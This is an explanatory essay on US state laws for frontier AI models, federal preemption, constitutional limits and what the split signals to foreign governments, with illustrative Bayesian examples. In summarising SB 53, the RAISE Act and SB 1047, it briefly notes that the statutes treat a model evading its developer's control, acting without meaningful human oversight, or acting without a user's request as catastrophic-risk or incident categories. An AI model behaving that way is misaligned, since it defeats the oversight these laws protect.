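# State frontier AI laws, federal preemption, and what a divided United States signals abroad

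## Who can regulate AI in the United States, and who can overrule whom

In the United States, the federal government and the states can both regulate companies that build artificial intelligence. Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law when states began writing their own. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws on the most powerful models. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), these laws center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Meanwhile, the White House and some members of Congress have tried to stop states from regulating AI at all.

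The state laws address "catastrophic risk," which California and New York define as a foreseeable and material risk that, in a single incident, a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

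### Which models and companies the laws cover

The laws define a foundation model as a system trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are foundation models. A frontier model is a foundation model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, where an operation is one elementary piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. A chip that performs a thousand trillion operations per second would need more than 3,000 years to reach that threshold, and ten thousand such chips would need about four months.

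That definition appears in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Both statutes count any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning toward the threshold along with the original training run, so a developer cannot avoid it by splitting the work into stages. A company becomes a frontier developer when it begins a training run of the required size, whether or not it ever releases the model. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year is a large frontier developer and has heavier duties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the New York law does not cover firms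 that only use, host or build on other companies' models.

Legislators chose computing power and revenue as thresholds largely for convenience, though neither measures danger. The California statute makes this fairly clear. It orders the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and to prefer tests that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let a developer know before training starts whether the law will apply. Training compute does well on all of these because a company has to plan and pay for it in advance, whereas a test of what the model can do would have to wait until the model existed. The revenue threshold is meant to spare small companies the cost of compliance. New York first identified its large developers by compute as well and later switched to California's revenue figure, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to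 Align More Closely with California*.

These proxies leave gaps. California's legislators conceded in the statute's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. One obvious way to produce such models is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to mimic a larger one. The original New York bill covered distilled models, but the final version does not, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

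### How a state makes law

States hold the police power, a general authority to govern for the health, safety and welfare of their residents. The federal government has no such authority and must base each law on a power the Constitution grants it. A state can therefore regulate an AI company without special permission, through a bill passed by a majority in both chambers of its legislature and signed by the governor.

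The California Senate accepted the final text of Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on September 13, 2025, by 29 votes to 8, and the bill became law on September 29, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). If the governor had vetoed it, two-thirds of each chamber could have overridden him, though California's legislators almost never override vetoes. New York can add a step, because its governor can sign a bill on the understanding that legislators will amend it afterwards. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on those terms in December 2025, according to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), so the text companies must obey differs from the one she signed.

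In both states, an elected attorney general enforces the law and also defends state laws in court. New York's attorney general can sue a large frontier developer for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The New York act gives private citizens no right to sue, so its enforcement depends a good deal on whether the attorney general chooses to act.

California and New York can matter this much because of where AI companies are based and where they sell. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are headquartered in or near San Francisco, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes California as the test bed for governing frontier models in the absence of federal action. New York's power over developers comes mostly from its market. The RAISE Act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, so a company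 with no office there must comply if it offers its model to New Yorkers.

### How federal law displaces state law

Preemption occurs when valid federal law displaces state law. It rests on the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, which makes federal law supreme over conflicting state law. Courts are guided by what Congress intended when they decide whether a state law is preempted, according to *Federal Preemption*, a primer for Congress (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023).

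Courts look first for express preemption, meaning words in a federal statute or regulation that explicitly displace state law. How much state law is displaced depends largely on the wording. A clause that covers all state laws "related to" a subject can have a very broad effect, while a savings clause, which lists kinds of state law that Congress wants to preserve, can narrow it.

Even if a federal law does not expressly override state law, a court may find implied preemption. Field preemption applies where federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that states have no room to add anything, as in nuclear safety. Conflict preemption applies where a company cannot obey both the state and federal laws, or where the state law stands in the way of what Congress was trying to achieve. Suppose Congress required AI developers to report accidents to a federal agency and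 wrote nothing about state law. A developer could obey both this law and a California reporting law by filing two reports, but a court could still strike down the state requirement if it concluded that Congress had wanted a single national system.

The states start with some advantage in these disputes. Under the presumption against preemption, judges assume that Congress did not mean to override the states' police power unless that purpose is clear. But the Supreme Court has applied the presumption inconsistently, as Adkins, Pepper and Sykes show, and in 2016 it suggested that the presumption does not apply when a statute expressly preempts state law. Any federal AI bill is likely to contain an express preemption clause, so the states cannot rely heavily on the presumption.

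How much state law survives federal preemption depends on whether Congress sets a floor or a ceiling. A floor displaces weaker state rules but leaves stricter ones in place, while a ceiling displaces both. Congress can also remove state rules without replacing them, as it did when it deregulated the airlines and barred states from regulating fares, routes and services. Mondaq, a legal commentary site, cites this example alongside the Clean Air Act, which requires states to get a federal waiver before setting their own emission limits for new cars. Two politicians who say they want "one national standard" for AI may therefore want opposite things, since that standard can be a demanding ceiling, a weak ceiling or almost no regulation.

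### The limit that applies when Congress has not acted

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. The Supreme Court has inferred from this power a limit on the states, called the dormant Commerce Clause, which applies even where Congress has passed no law. This doctrine is the basis for the main constitutional argument against state AI laws that requires no action by Congress.

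The doctrine forbids states to discriminate against out-of-state businesses to favour their own. This poses little threat to the AI laws, since none of the significant ones treats in-state and out-of-state companies differently, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *HAL 9000 Among the Several States*. The doctrine also restrains laws that treat everyone alike but burden interstate trade too heavily. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a case about an Arizona rule that cantaloupes grown in the state also had to be packed there, an even-handed law survives unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits".

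The Supreme Court returned to this issue in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California voters had banned the sale of pork from animals confined so tightly that they could not turn around. Nearly all the affected farms were in other states, and two producers' associations argued that California was in effect regulating those farms. The Court ruled against the associations, and all nine Justices refused to adopt a near-automatic rule against state laws that control conduct in other states, because a great many ordinary state laws have that effect.

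Beyond that point the Justices split, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023). Five Justices thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce, and six thought courts can carry out the *Pike* balancing. The producers still lost because five Justices voted against them, though for different reasons. Justices Gorsuch, Thomas and Barrett held that judges cannot weigh economic costs against moral concerns, while Justices Sotomayor and Kagan saw no substantial burden to weigh. The Congressional Research Service concluded that future challengers would have to allege discrimination before a court would do any balancing. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the six Justices who rejected or declined to adopt such a narrow view of *Pike*, and lower courts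 could disagree with it.

Lawyers dispute what this means for AI. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), argues that some state proposals impose national costs that substantially outweigh their local benefits. Frazier (2026), in *The Obstruction Doctrine*, goes further and argues that the Constitution bars individual states from deciding certain questions of national consequence, though he says courts have followed this principle without naming it. On the other side, Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, thinks the frontier safety laws would probably survive. In his view, whether the RAISE Act makes New Yorkers safer is a policy judgment for the legislature that a federal court is unlikely to override, and the *Pike* Court itself distinguished safety rules from the packing rule it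 struck down.

Another argument for the states is that technology companies can now adjust their products to each state's rules. The Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* relies heavily on this argument, citing tools such as geolocation. It works well for a chatbot feature that a company can switch off in one state, but less well for a duty that applies to the whole model, because a developer has one set of model weights (the numbers that training produces) and cannot secure them for Californians alone. The better defence of SB 53 and the RAISE Act is that few of their requirements would conflict. California allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident and New York allows 72 hours, so a company that meets the shorter deadline will ordinarily meet both. If states begin to impose requirements that a developer cannot satisfy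 together, the question becomes much harder, and *Ross* left it open.

### Federal money as leverage

The federal government can also try to use grants to get states to comply. According to Bullock, federal grants to state and local governments total about a trillion dollars a year, more than a quarter of it discretionary. Congress may attach conditions to this money. An agency acting for the president has much less freedom to do so because the Constitution's Spending Clause gives Congress the power over funds, as legal experts pointed out in Axios' *Why Trump's AI executive order could crumble in court* (2025). According to the Harvard Law Review essay, a valid condition must be authorised by Congress, relate to the purpose of the grant, and be clear enough for a state to know what it is accepting.

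A recent immigration dispute gives some idea of how courts apply these limits. The Department of Transportation tried to make all its grant recipients help enforce federal immigration law. States sued, and in November 2025 a federal trial court in Rhode Island ruled that the department had exceeded its authority under the grant statutes, acted arbitrarily in breach of the Administrative Procedure Act, and violated the Spending Clause. Bullock warned that higher courts might not uphold the decision.

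States would find it harder to challenge decisions about federal broadband grants, known as BEAD funds. Congress exempted these decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act and told courts hearing challenges under the BEAD statute to uphold them unless there was corruption, fraud or misconduct. Bullock still sees plausible arguments for the states, but he notes that a state may give up its AI law simply because a lawsuit could delay the money for years. This pressure is greatest on poor and rural states. California and New York, which wrote the laws that matter most to frontier developers, can better afford to go without the grants.

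### What a president's order can do

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It can set priorities, tell agencies to review grants and tell government lawyers to look for cases. It cannot void a state statute, because the Supremacy Clause gives force to federal law, not to a president's preferences. Steptoe's *Executive Order on AI* states that only Congress can do that. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Can an Executive Order Preempt State AI Regulation* reports that Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, made the same point when President Trump announced his plan to block state AI regulation.

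Federal agencies can preempt state law through regulations only where Congress has given them the authority. An executive order also doesn't create new grounds for a lawsuit. According to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, the Justice Department must show that a state law violates a federal statute or the Constitution. So when President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws in December 2025, all of those laws stayed in force. To stop one through a lawsuit, the administration has to challenge that specific law and persuade a judge to block it.

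A state law and a presidential campaign against it can therefore coexist for years, and both can be lawful. Other countries cannot settle the matter by dealing with the states directly, because the Constitution bars states from making treaties. They must negotiate with the federal government, even though the statutes on catastrophic risk come from California, New York and Illinois. When a state restrains its AI companies and the president attacks the restraint, it is unclear what position the United States has communicated to other countries.

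## How a foreign government can read a country that disagrees with itself

Governments often have to judge another country's intentions without being able to trust what it tells them. Political scientists have long studied how they do this, mostly in cases where one country threatens war and its rival has to decide whether to believe the threat. A government that wants to know how seriously the United States takes catastrophic risk from AI has a similar problem. If it thinks Americans are worried enough to restrain their own developers, it may be more willing to restrain its own.

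### Why cost makes a message believable

Any government can claim to worry about AI, because the claim requires no sacrifice. A foreign official learns more from a costly signal, political scientists' term for an action that requires more sacrifice than a government without that worry would accept. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. A leader ties his hands by making a public commitment that voters at home will punish him for breaking, so he suffers only if he backs down. A leader sinks costs by spending money at the start, for example to mobilise troops, that he cannot recover whatever happens next.

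In Fearon's mathematical model of a crisis, leaders never bluff with either method once each side responds as well as it can to the other. If a cheap troop movement could fool a rival, every leader would try it and rivals would learn to ignore it, so only an expense that a bluffer would refuse to pay carries any information. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, objected that real actions such as mobilisation both cost money and improve the chance of winning a war. In his model, which includes both effects, leaders can bluff. Even an expensive action is therefore better treated as evidence than as proof.

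Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied these ideas to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023) and expanded Fearon's two methods to four. The table gives CSET's examples and, in the last column, the closest equivalent in a state AI law.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | CSET's examples | Closest equivalent in a state AI law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only on backing down | Policy statements, votes in international bodies, public commitments to test models | A governor's public support for the law, which makes repeal embarrassing |
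| Sunk costs | At the start | Licensing and registration requirements, large investments in testing facilities | The political effort of passing a bill that the industry opposes |
| Installment costs | Over the following years | Continuing verification of AI systems, accounting for chips in data centers | Yearly spending on enforcement and on defending the law in court |
| Reducible costs | At the start, with a chance to recover them | More interpretable models, work on technical standards | A developer's compliance system, which may later help it win customers |

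The table also shows a difficulty in treating a law as a costly signal. Legislators can vote for a law that is expensive for developers without giving up anything themselves, so a foreign official can learn very little from compliance spending about how worried the legislators were. The official has to look instead at what the legislators gave up, such as campaign donations, time they could have spent on other bills, or federal money for their state.

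CSET also warned that a country can send several signals at once and that these can contradict each other. Its three case studies cover military AI, the American government's promotion of democratic values in AI, and companies' release of language models, but none concerns a national government in conflict with its own states. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that some signals are unintentional, which is probably true of the state laws. California's legislators wrote SB 53 to regulate companies and had no particular reason to impress Beijing or Brussels, so the law is somewhat better evidence of what they believe.

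### What changes when a country has more than one sender

In Fearon's model, the same leader sends the signal, bears its consequences and later decides whether to follow through. In American AI policy, state legislators bear the consequences of passing a law, but the president decides whether to negotiate with other countries. He breaks no promise of his own when he attacks a California statute, so voters have no reason to punish him for inconsistency. A foreign government that used only Fearon's model would conclude that it could learn almost nothing about the president from the law.

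Putnam (1988) argued in *Diplomacy and domestic politics* that a national leader negotiates at two tables, one with foreign leaders and the other with the legislators, agencies and interest groups whose support the leader needs to carry out an agreement. He called the set of all agreements that this domestic group would approve a "win-set". Two countries can make a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

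Putnam's main example was the 1978 Bonn summit. West Germany promised a fiscal stimulus worth 1 percent of its national output, Japan promised to work toward 7 percent growth, and President Carter promised to free domestic oil prices by the end of 1980. In each country, a powerful minority already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding but could not get it adopted alone. American negotiators occasionally invited their foreign counterparts to press the United States harder on oil imports. Carter began lifting price controls the following year, and Putnam thought Carter probably would not have done so without the summit.

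Putnam concluded that internal division can make a country easier to negotiate with. Suppose 45 percent of voters would accept agreement A but not B, 45 percent would accept B but not A, and 10 percent would accept either. A and B would each win 55 percent of the vote if the alternative were no agreement, so negotiators could choose between them. If instead 90 percent would accept only A and 10 percent would accept either, B would get just 10 percent and negotiators would have only one option. A foreign government that wants an AI agreement may therefore prefer a divided United States to one united in opposing any limits.

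But in Putnam's theory the leader also has a veto, because an agreement cannot win approval at home unless he presents it. In 1919 perhaps 80 percent of the American public and the Senate favoured the Versailles Treaty with certain reservations, and Britain and France would have accepted them. President Wilson refused the reservations, and the treaty failed. Applied to AI, the theory implies that state laws reveal domestic support for an agreement, but that this support does little good until the president changes his mind about negotiating or someone more willing replaces him.

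Foreign governments could try to strengthen the states' side by praising their laws. Putnam found that outside pressure often helps the domestic group that agrees with it, but he expected a backlash if voters see the foreign country as an adversary. Praise for SB 53 from Canada would probably do no harm, while praise from China could give the law's opponents a useful argument.

### What an opposition can reveal about the government

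Schultz (1998), in *Domestic Opposition and Signaling in International Crises*, went further and argued that opponents can reveal what the government itself is likely to do. In his model, a government and an opposition party both declare whether they support using force, and a rival country considers both declarations. Levy and Mabe, in *Politically Motivated Opposition to War* (2004), explain that the opposition has the same information as the government and wants to replace it. If the opposition expects a popular victory, it supports the government to share the credit. If it expects an unpopular failure, it objects and waits to benefit from the discontent. Its support therefore makes a threat more believable, while its objections suggest that the government will probably back down. Ramsay, in *Politics at the Water's Edge*, also found that an opposition can reveal a government's private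 information, and that it is believable because democratic competition is public.

A foreign government could find the split over AI hopeful. If the White House promises to let developers race ahead and opposition politicians respond with safety laws, it could infer that these politicians expect the race to become unpopular. The administration can read the same polls, so it may expect this too and eventually retreat.

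That inference depends on assumptions that fit AI poorly. State legislators do not see the classified AI assessments that reach the president, so they may know less than he does. The inference also requires their position to depend on what they expect to happen. Levy and Mabe point out that if an opposition always supported the government, a rival would learn nothing from its support. A rival would learn just as little from constant opposition, and some Democratic politicians might oppose President Trump's AI policy whatever it was.

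Levy and Mabe also show that politicians sometimes resist a policy because they expect it to succeed. In July 1914 the Hungarian prime minister, István Tisza, at first opposed a war against Serbia, partly because he feared that victory would strengthen Vienna at Hungary's expense. A governor with presidential ambitions could likewise attack the administration's AI policy because he worries that voters will like it. In that case, a foreign government would be wrong to conclude from his attack that he expects the policy to fail.

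Schultz also assumed that the opposition cannot stop the government from acting. *Opposition Politics and International Crises* drops this assumption and models an opposition with its own political resources, which can limit the government's choices as well as reveal them. American states are much more like this opposition than like a party that can only make speeches. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents whether or not the president wants them to. So the law can benefit a foreign government by making developers safer, even if that government concludes that the White House has no interest in catastrophic risk.

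### Why more information can mislead

Bernard Finel and Kristin Lord were much less optimistic about open societies. Their 1999 article, as summarised in The Wilson Quarterly's *Too Much Information*, examined seven crises between the War of 1812 and the Sino-Soviet border dispute of 1969. Neither side wanted war in any of them, but four ended in war. Finel and Lord found that openness often made the crisis worse.

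A clear example is the 1967 war between Israel and Egypt. Israel's press reported both its leaders' most belligerent statements and Israelis' disagreements about how to respond to Egypt. President Nasser of Egypt had so much material that he could find support for whatever he already believed, and he wrongly decided that he could safely prolong the crisis for political gain. In 1898 the British and French press made a dispute over the Upper Nile more dangerous by emphasising hostile statements and playing down conciliatory ones. The two governments avoided war partly through secret diplomacy, and only because France accepted a humiliating defeat.

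On this view, a reassuring message from a government's opponents may not reassure anyone. An official who thinks the United States is racing for dominance can cite the president's executive order against state AI laws, and a colleague who wants negotiations can cite SB 53. Neither has to change his mind. (What foreign governments have actually made of the laws is a separate question, which theory cannot answer.)

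Finel and Lord's seven cases cannot show how often openness helps. All seven were disputes that had already become crises, so the study missed any that openness had defused earlier. Schultz's model suggests there should be many of these, since a government that expects loud opposition at home will often avoid making a threat in the first place.

Even so, their account of how officials interpret foreign politics seems more realistic. In Schultz's model, the rival understands why the opposition behaves as it does and discounts its message accordingly. Putnam found that negotiators at Bonn usually misjudged one another's domestic politics, even though they represented friendly democracies in close contact. *Lost in Transmission* (Casler and Jost, 2025) shows that the sender's own institutions can also garble a message, as India's did in its negotiations with China in 1962 and with Pakistan in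 1965. A foreign ministry with few specialists in American state politics could easily misread a California statute.

### A worked example with two beliefs

A foreign analyst can avoid some of this confusion by asking a separate question about each sender. The example below uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. Its numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured the real values.

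The analyst sees a state pass a frontier AI law and the administration then attack it. For each observation, she estimates a likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the observation is if a hypothesis is true as it is if the hypothesis is false. She divides her starting probability that the hypothesis is true by the probability that it is false to get the odds, multiplies the odds by each ratio, and converts the result back into a probability.

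Her first hypothesis, that the administration is concerned about catastrophic risk, starts with a probability of 0.40, or odds of about 0.67 (0.40/0.60). She thinks the state had a 0.50 chance of passing the law if the administration is concerned and a 0.45 chance if it is not, because state legislators mostly make up their own minds. The ratio of these chances is 1.11, which raises the odds to 0.74 and the probability to about 0.43. She estimates that a concerned administration would attack the law with probability 0.30 and an unconcerned one with probability 0.70. This ratio is 0.43, which lowers the odds to 0.32 and the probability to 0.24.

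The analyst also considers whether the state's voters and legislators are concerned, starting from a probability of 0.50, or even odds. She thinks the law is three times as likely to pass if they are concerned as if they are not. She gives the White House's attack on the law a likelihood ratio of 1, because she expects the White House to oppose it whatever the state's voters think. The odds that they are concerned become 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75.

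| Hypothesis | At the start | After the state passes the law | After the administration attacks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The administration is concerned | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Voters and legislators are concerned | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The two events have given her good reason to think worse of the administration's intentions and better of the voters'. If she had asked only whether "the United States" is concerned, she might have started at a probability of 0.45, used likelihood ratios of 3 for the law and 0.43 for the attack, and finished at 0.51. She would have concluded that she had learned almost nothing.

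If a foreign government is considering whether to propose an agreement with the United States this year, the administration's attitude matters most, because only the president can negotiate one. If it is planning for the next decade, it should pay more attention to the voters, who will choose his successors.

She could easily misjudge the ratios. If the White House attacks only laws that would really restrain developers, the attack is some evidence that the legislators were serious, and its ratio for the second hypothesis should be above 1. She also has to be careful when other states act. New York revised its RAISE Act to follow California's law closely, so she would overstate how much she had learned if she multiplied by 3 again as though New York had decided independently.

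### Whether federal opposition makes a state law more informative

Federal opposition could make a state AI law stronger evidence that the legislators who passed it worry about catastrophic risk. Once the White House threatens states with lawsuits and the loss of grants, voting for such a law becomes riskier. Legislators who care only a little about catastrophic risk are likely to give up first, so those who continue are more likely to care a lot.

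In the worked example, the ratio of 3 could come from a concerned legislature that passes the law with probability 0.60 and an unconcerned one that passes it with probability 0.20. Suppose federal threats reduce these probabilities to 0.45 and 0.09. The law becomes less likely to pass in both cases, but the ratio rises to 5. If the law passed, an analyst who started at 0.50 would reach 0.83 instead of 0.75.

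This works only if defiance hurts the people who vote for the law. In a state where the president is unpopular, it may help them. A Democratic governor can raise money and attract national attention by fighting President Trump, even if he has no interest in AI. California sued the first Trump administration more than 100 times, so one more dispute would hardly alarm its politicians. Rich states also have less to fear from losing broadband grants. If defiance attracts politicians who do not care about AI, the probabilities might become 0.70 and 0.35. The ratio would then fall to 2, and the analyst's estimate would reach only 0.67.

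The same law should therefore count for more when the president's own party passes it. Republican legislators who defy a Republican president may face a primary challenge or lose his endorsement, and they gain little from Democrats' praise. Utah's HB 286, a Republican bill that the White House opposed, is the closest example. Suppose a concerned Republican legislature would pass such a law with probability 0.20 and an unconcerned one with probability 0.02. The likelihood ratio is then 10, and passage would raise an analyst's probability that the legislature is concerned from 0.50 to 0.91.

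| Situation | Concerned legislature passes the law | Unconcerned legislature passes it | Ratio | Belief after passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No federal opposition | 0.60 | 0.20 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Defiance is costly | 0.45 | 0.09 | 5 | 0.83 |
| Defiance wins votes | 0.70 | 0.35 | 2 | 0.67 |
| The president's own party controls the state | 0.20 | 0.02 | 10 | 0.91 |

She would learn much less from the failure of a Republican bill. With these numbers, even a concerned legislature fails to pass it 80 percent of the time, so failure would lower her belief only from 0.50 to 0.45. A bill's failure under White House pressure is therefore weak evidence that a state's Republicans do not care.

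The objection about winning votes is strong, but it doesn't explain why a politician who merely wanted to defy the president on AI would choose catastrophic risk over a more popular subject, such as protecting children from chatbots. California also enacted SB 53 more than two months before President Trump signed his order, so the order cannot have made voting for the bill politically riskier. Congress, however, had already tried to block state AI laws earlier that year. On balance, federal opposition probably makes a law from California or New York only slightly more informative, but it could make one from a Republican state much more so.

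### Who can bind the United States abroad

States cannot make treaties, so only the federal government can make a binding promise on behalf of the United States. Under the Constitution, the president can make a treaty if two-thirds of the senators present consent, so 34 senators can block one when all 100 are present. The president can also make executive agreements, either with the approval of ordinary majorities in Congress or, on some subjects, on his own authority. California, New York and Illinois together elect six senators, so voters' concern about AI in those states is weak evidence that a treaty on AI would pass.

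States may make agreements short of treaties, but the Compact Clause requires Congress to consent to any "agreement or compact" with a foreign power. In *Virginia v. Tennessee* (1893), a border dispute between two states, the Supreme Court read this clause narrowly and required consent only for agreements that increase state power and encroach on federal power. It has never settled whether this reading also applies to agreements with foreign governments. States have signed many such agreements without asking Congress, usually in non-binding language.

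Courts can also strike down a state law that interferes with national foreign policy, even if the state has signed nothing. In 1996 Massachusetts restricted its purchases from companies that did business with Burma, whose military government was abusing human rights. Congress passed its own sanctions three months later and gave the president power to adjust them. The European Union and Japan brought complaints against the United States at the World Trade Organization over the Massachusetts law. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court unanimously held that federal law preempted the state's. The Justices reasoned that the state law weakened the president's ability to bargain with Burma and to speak for the nation with "one voice".

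The Court went further in *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), striking down a California law that required insurers to disclose policies that they or related companies had sold in Europe before and during the Holocaust. President Clinton had agreed with Germany that a foundation would handle claims from that period. Five Justices held that California's law conflicted with the president's policy, although neither Congress nor the agreement had expressly preempted it. The four dissenters objected that judges should not infer such a conflict when the agreement did not mention state disclosure laws.

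These cases give the administration limited help against the AI laws. Congress has passed no statute on AI diplomacy comparable to the Burma sanctions, and SB 53 does not single out any foreign country. In *Barclays Bank v. Franchise Tax Board* (1994), the Court upheld a California tax method that foreign governments had protested for years. It held that statements of executive policy without the force of law could not invalidate a state tax that Congress had chosen to tolerate. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Court held that President George W. Bush could not order Texas to comply with a judgment of the International Court of Justice, and it described *Garamendi* as part of a narrow line of cases about settling claims with foreign countries.

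The administration would have a stronger case if the president signed an AI agreement with another government and a state law clearly conflicted with it. Its lawyers could then rely on *Garamendi*, and the states would cite *Medellín* in reply. Until then, the "one voice" doctrine determines who can make promises for the country, but it gives the president no general power to stop states from regulating their own companies in ways that foreigners notice.

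### The states after the Paris withdrawal

The closest precedent for the split over AI is the climate dispute that began on June 1, 2017, when President Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. Under the agreement, each country sets its own target for cutting greenhouse gas emissions. President Obama had joined without a Senate vote, so Trump could also leave without one. In response, the governors of California, New York and Washington formed the United States Climate Alliance and committed their states to Obama's national target of cutting emissions 26 to 28 percent from 2005 levels by 2025. Within days, more than a thousand mayors, governors, companies and universities had signed the "We Are Still In" declaration.

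Foreign governments were willing to deal with the states. President Xi Jinping received California's governor, Jerry Brown, in Beijing five days after the announcement, and California signed an agreement on clean technology with China's science ministry. Germany's environment minister issued a joint statement with Brown a few days later. Fiji, which presided over that year's United Nations climate conference in Bonn, made him its special adviser for states and regions. During the conference, Canada and Mexico announced they would cooperate with the Climate Alliance.

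None of these governments accepted the states' pledges as a replacement for the national one. Only countries and the European Union can be parties to the Paris Agreement, and federal diplomats still held the American seat in Bonn. The meetings are also weak evidence of what foreign leaders believed. Xi gave up very little by meeting Brown, and the meeting let him look more responsible than the American president. Showing that the pledges reassured China would require evidence that its officials raised their forecasts of American cuts or changed their own plans as a result. No other country followed the United States out of the agreement during Trump's first term, but most had reasons to stay that were unrelated to California.

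In 2019, the Trump administration's Justice Department sued over one of the states' foreign arrangements, California's 2013 agreement to link its carbon market with Quebec's so that companies could use permits from either. A federal trial judge rejected the department's arguments under the Treaty and Compact Clauses in March 2020 and its broader foreign affairs argument that July. The department appealed, then dropped the case after President Biden took office. In the view of one trial court, then, a state can have practical dealings with a foreign government over the president's objections.

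The states' pledges did not predict federal policy under Trump. The United States formally left the Paris Agreement in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 under Biden, and began leaving again in January 2025 when Trump returned to office. The pledges were a better guide to policy under a Democrat, although a foreign diplomat could have learned the same thing from the Democratic Party's platform.

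State AI laws are in most ways better evidence than the climate pledges. Signatories could abandon the "We Are Still In" declaration without penalty, whereas SB 53 and the RAISE Act are statutes with fines. The AI laws also reach a much larger share of the problem, because California is home to several of the most important frontier developers but produces only a small part of American emissions.

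The United States had pledged a numerical emissions target to other countries, so when the president abandoned it, states could adopt that target and foreign governments could measure each state's progress against it. The United States has made no comparable commitment on frontier AI, so foreign governments have to judge state AI laws by the duties they impose and by what their sponsors risked to pass them.

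## 2024: California passes SB 1047 and its governor vetoes it

State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat who represents San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, on February 7, 2024. Both chambers of California's legislature passed it in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it on September 29. The bill would have placed heavier duties on developers than the laws California and New York later enacted. The dispute over it was almost entirely among Democrats.

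### What the bill would have required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models", meaning those whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Fine-tuning a covered model created a new one if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million of computing. California's Government Operations Agency would have set the computing thresholds from 2027, but the dollar amounts could have changed only with inflation. The bill had no revenue threshold, so a start-up that raised enough money to train a covered model would have had the same duties as Google.

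Many duties also extended to "covered model derivatives", which included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and some fine-tuned copies. This mattered most to developers of open models, such as Meta, which publish their model weights so that anyone can run and alter them. They would have had to consider what other people might do to their models after release.

The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which it defined as any of the following:

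- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that causes mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carries out or gives precise instructions for;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
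- other harms of comparable severity.

SB 1047 did not define "mass casualties", whereas the later laws set a figure of more than 50 people. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers such as foreign intelligence services. The developer would also have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under its control, but not copies that other people had already downloaded.

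The bill also required the developer to write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for critical harm, what safeguards it would use and when it would shut the model down. The protocol had to be detailed enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had complied. The developer had to follow the protocol, review it every year and publish a copy, from which it could remove trade secrets and dangerous details.

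The bill would have required a developer to assess, before releasing a model, whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and to keep records that would let others repeat its tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have released the model or used it for anything except training, evaluation and legal compliance. This ban is probably the most important difference from the later disclosure laws. The developer would have made the first judgment about risk itself, since the bill required no licence or government approval.

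The bill would also have given developers a general duty to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm. A court would have considered how good the company's protocol was, whether the company followed it, how thoroughly the company investigated the risks, and how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. A company that did much less than its rivals would therefore have been easier to sue.

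From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year. The bill also required a senior executive to sign an annual statement to the attorney general, and the company to report safety incidents, such as the theft of model weights or a model acting without a user's request, within 72 hours. Employees could have warned the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner about an unreasonable risk of critical harm even if their employer had broken no law. The bill protected employees from retaliation, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

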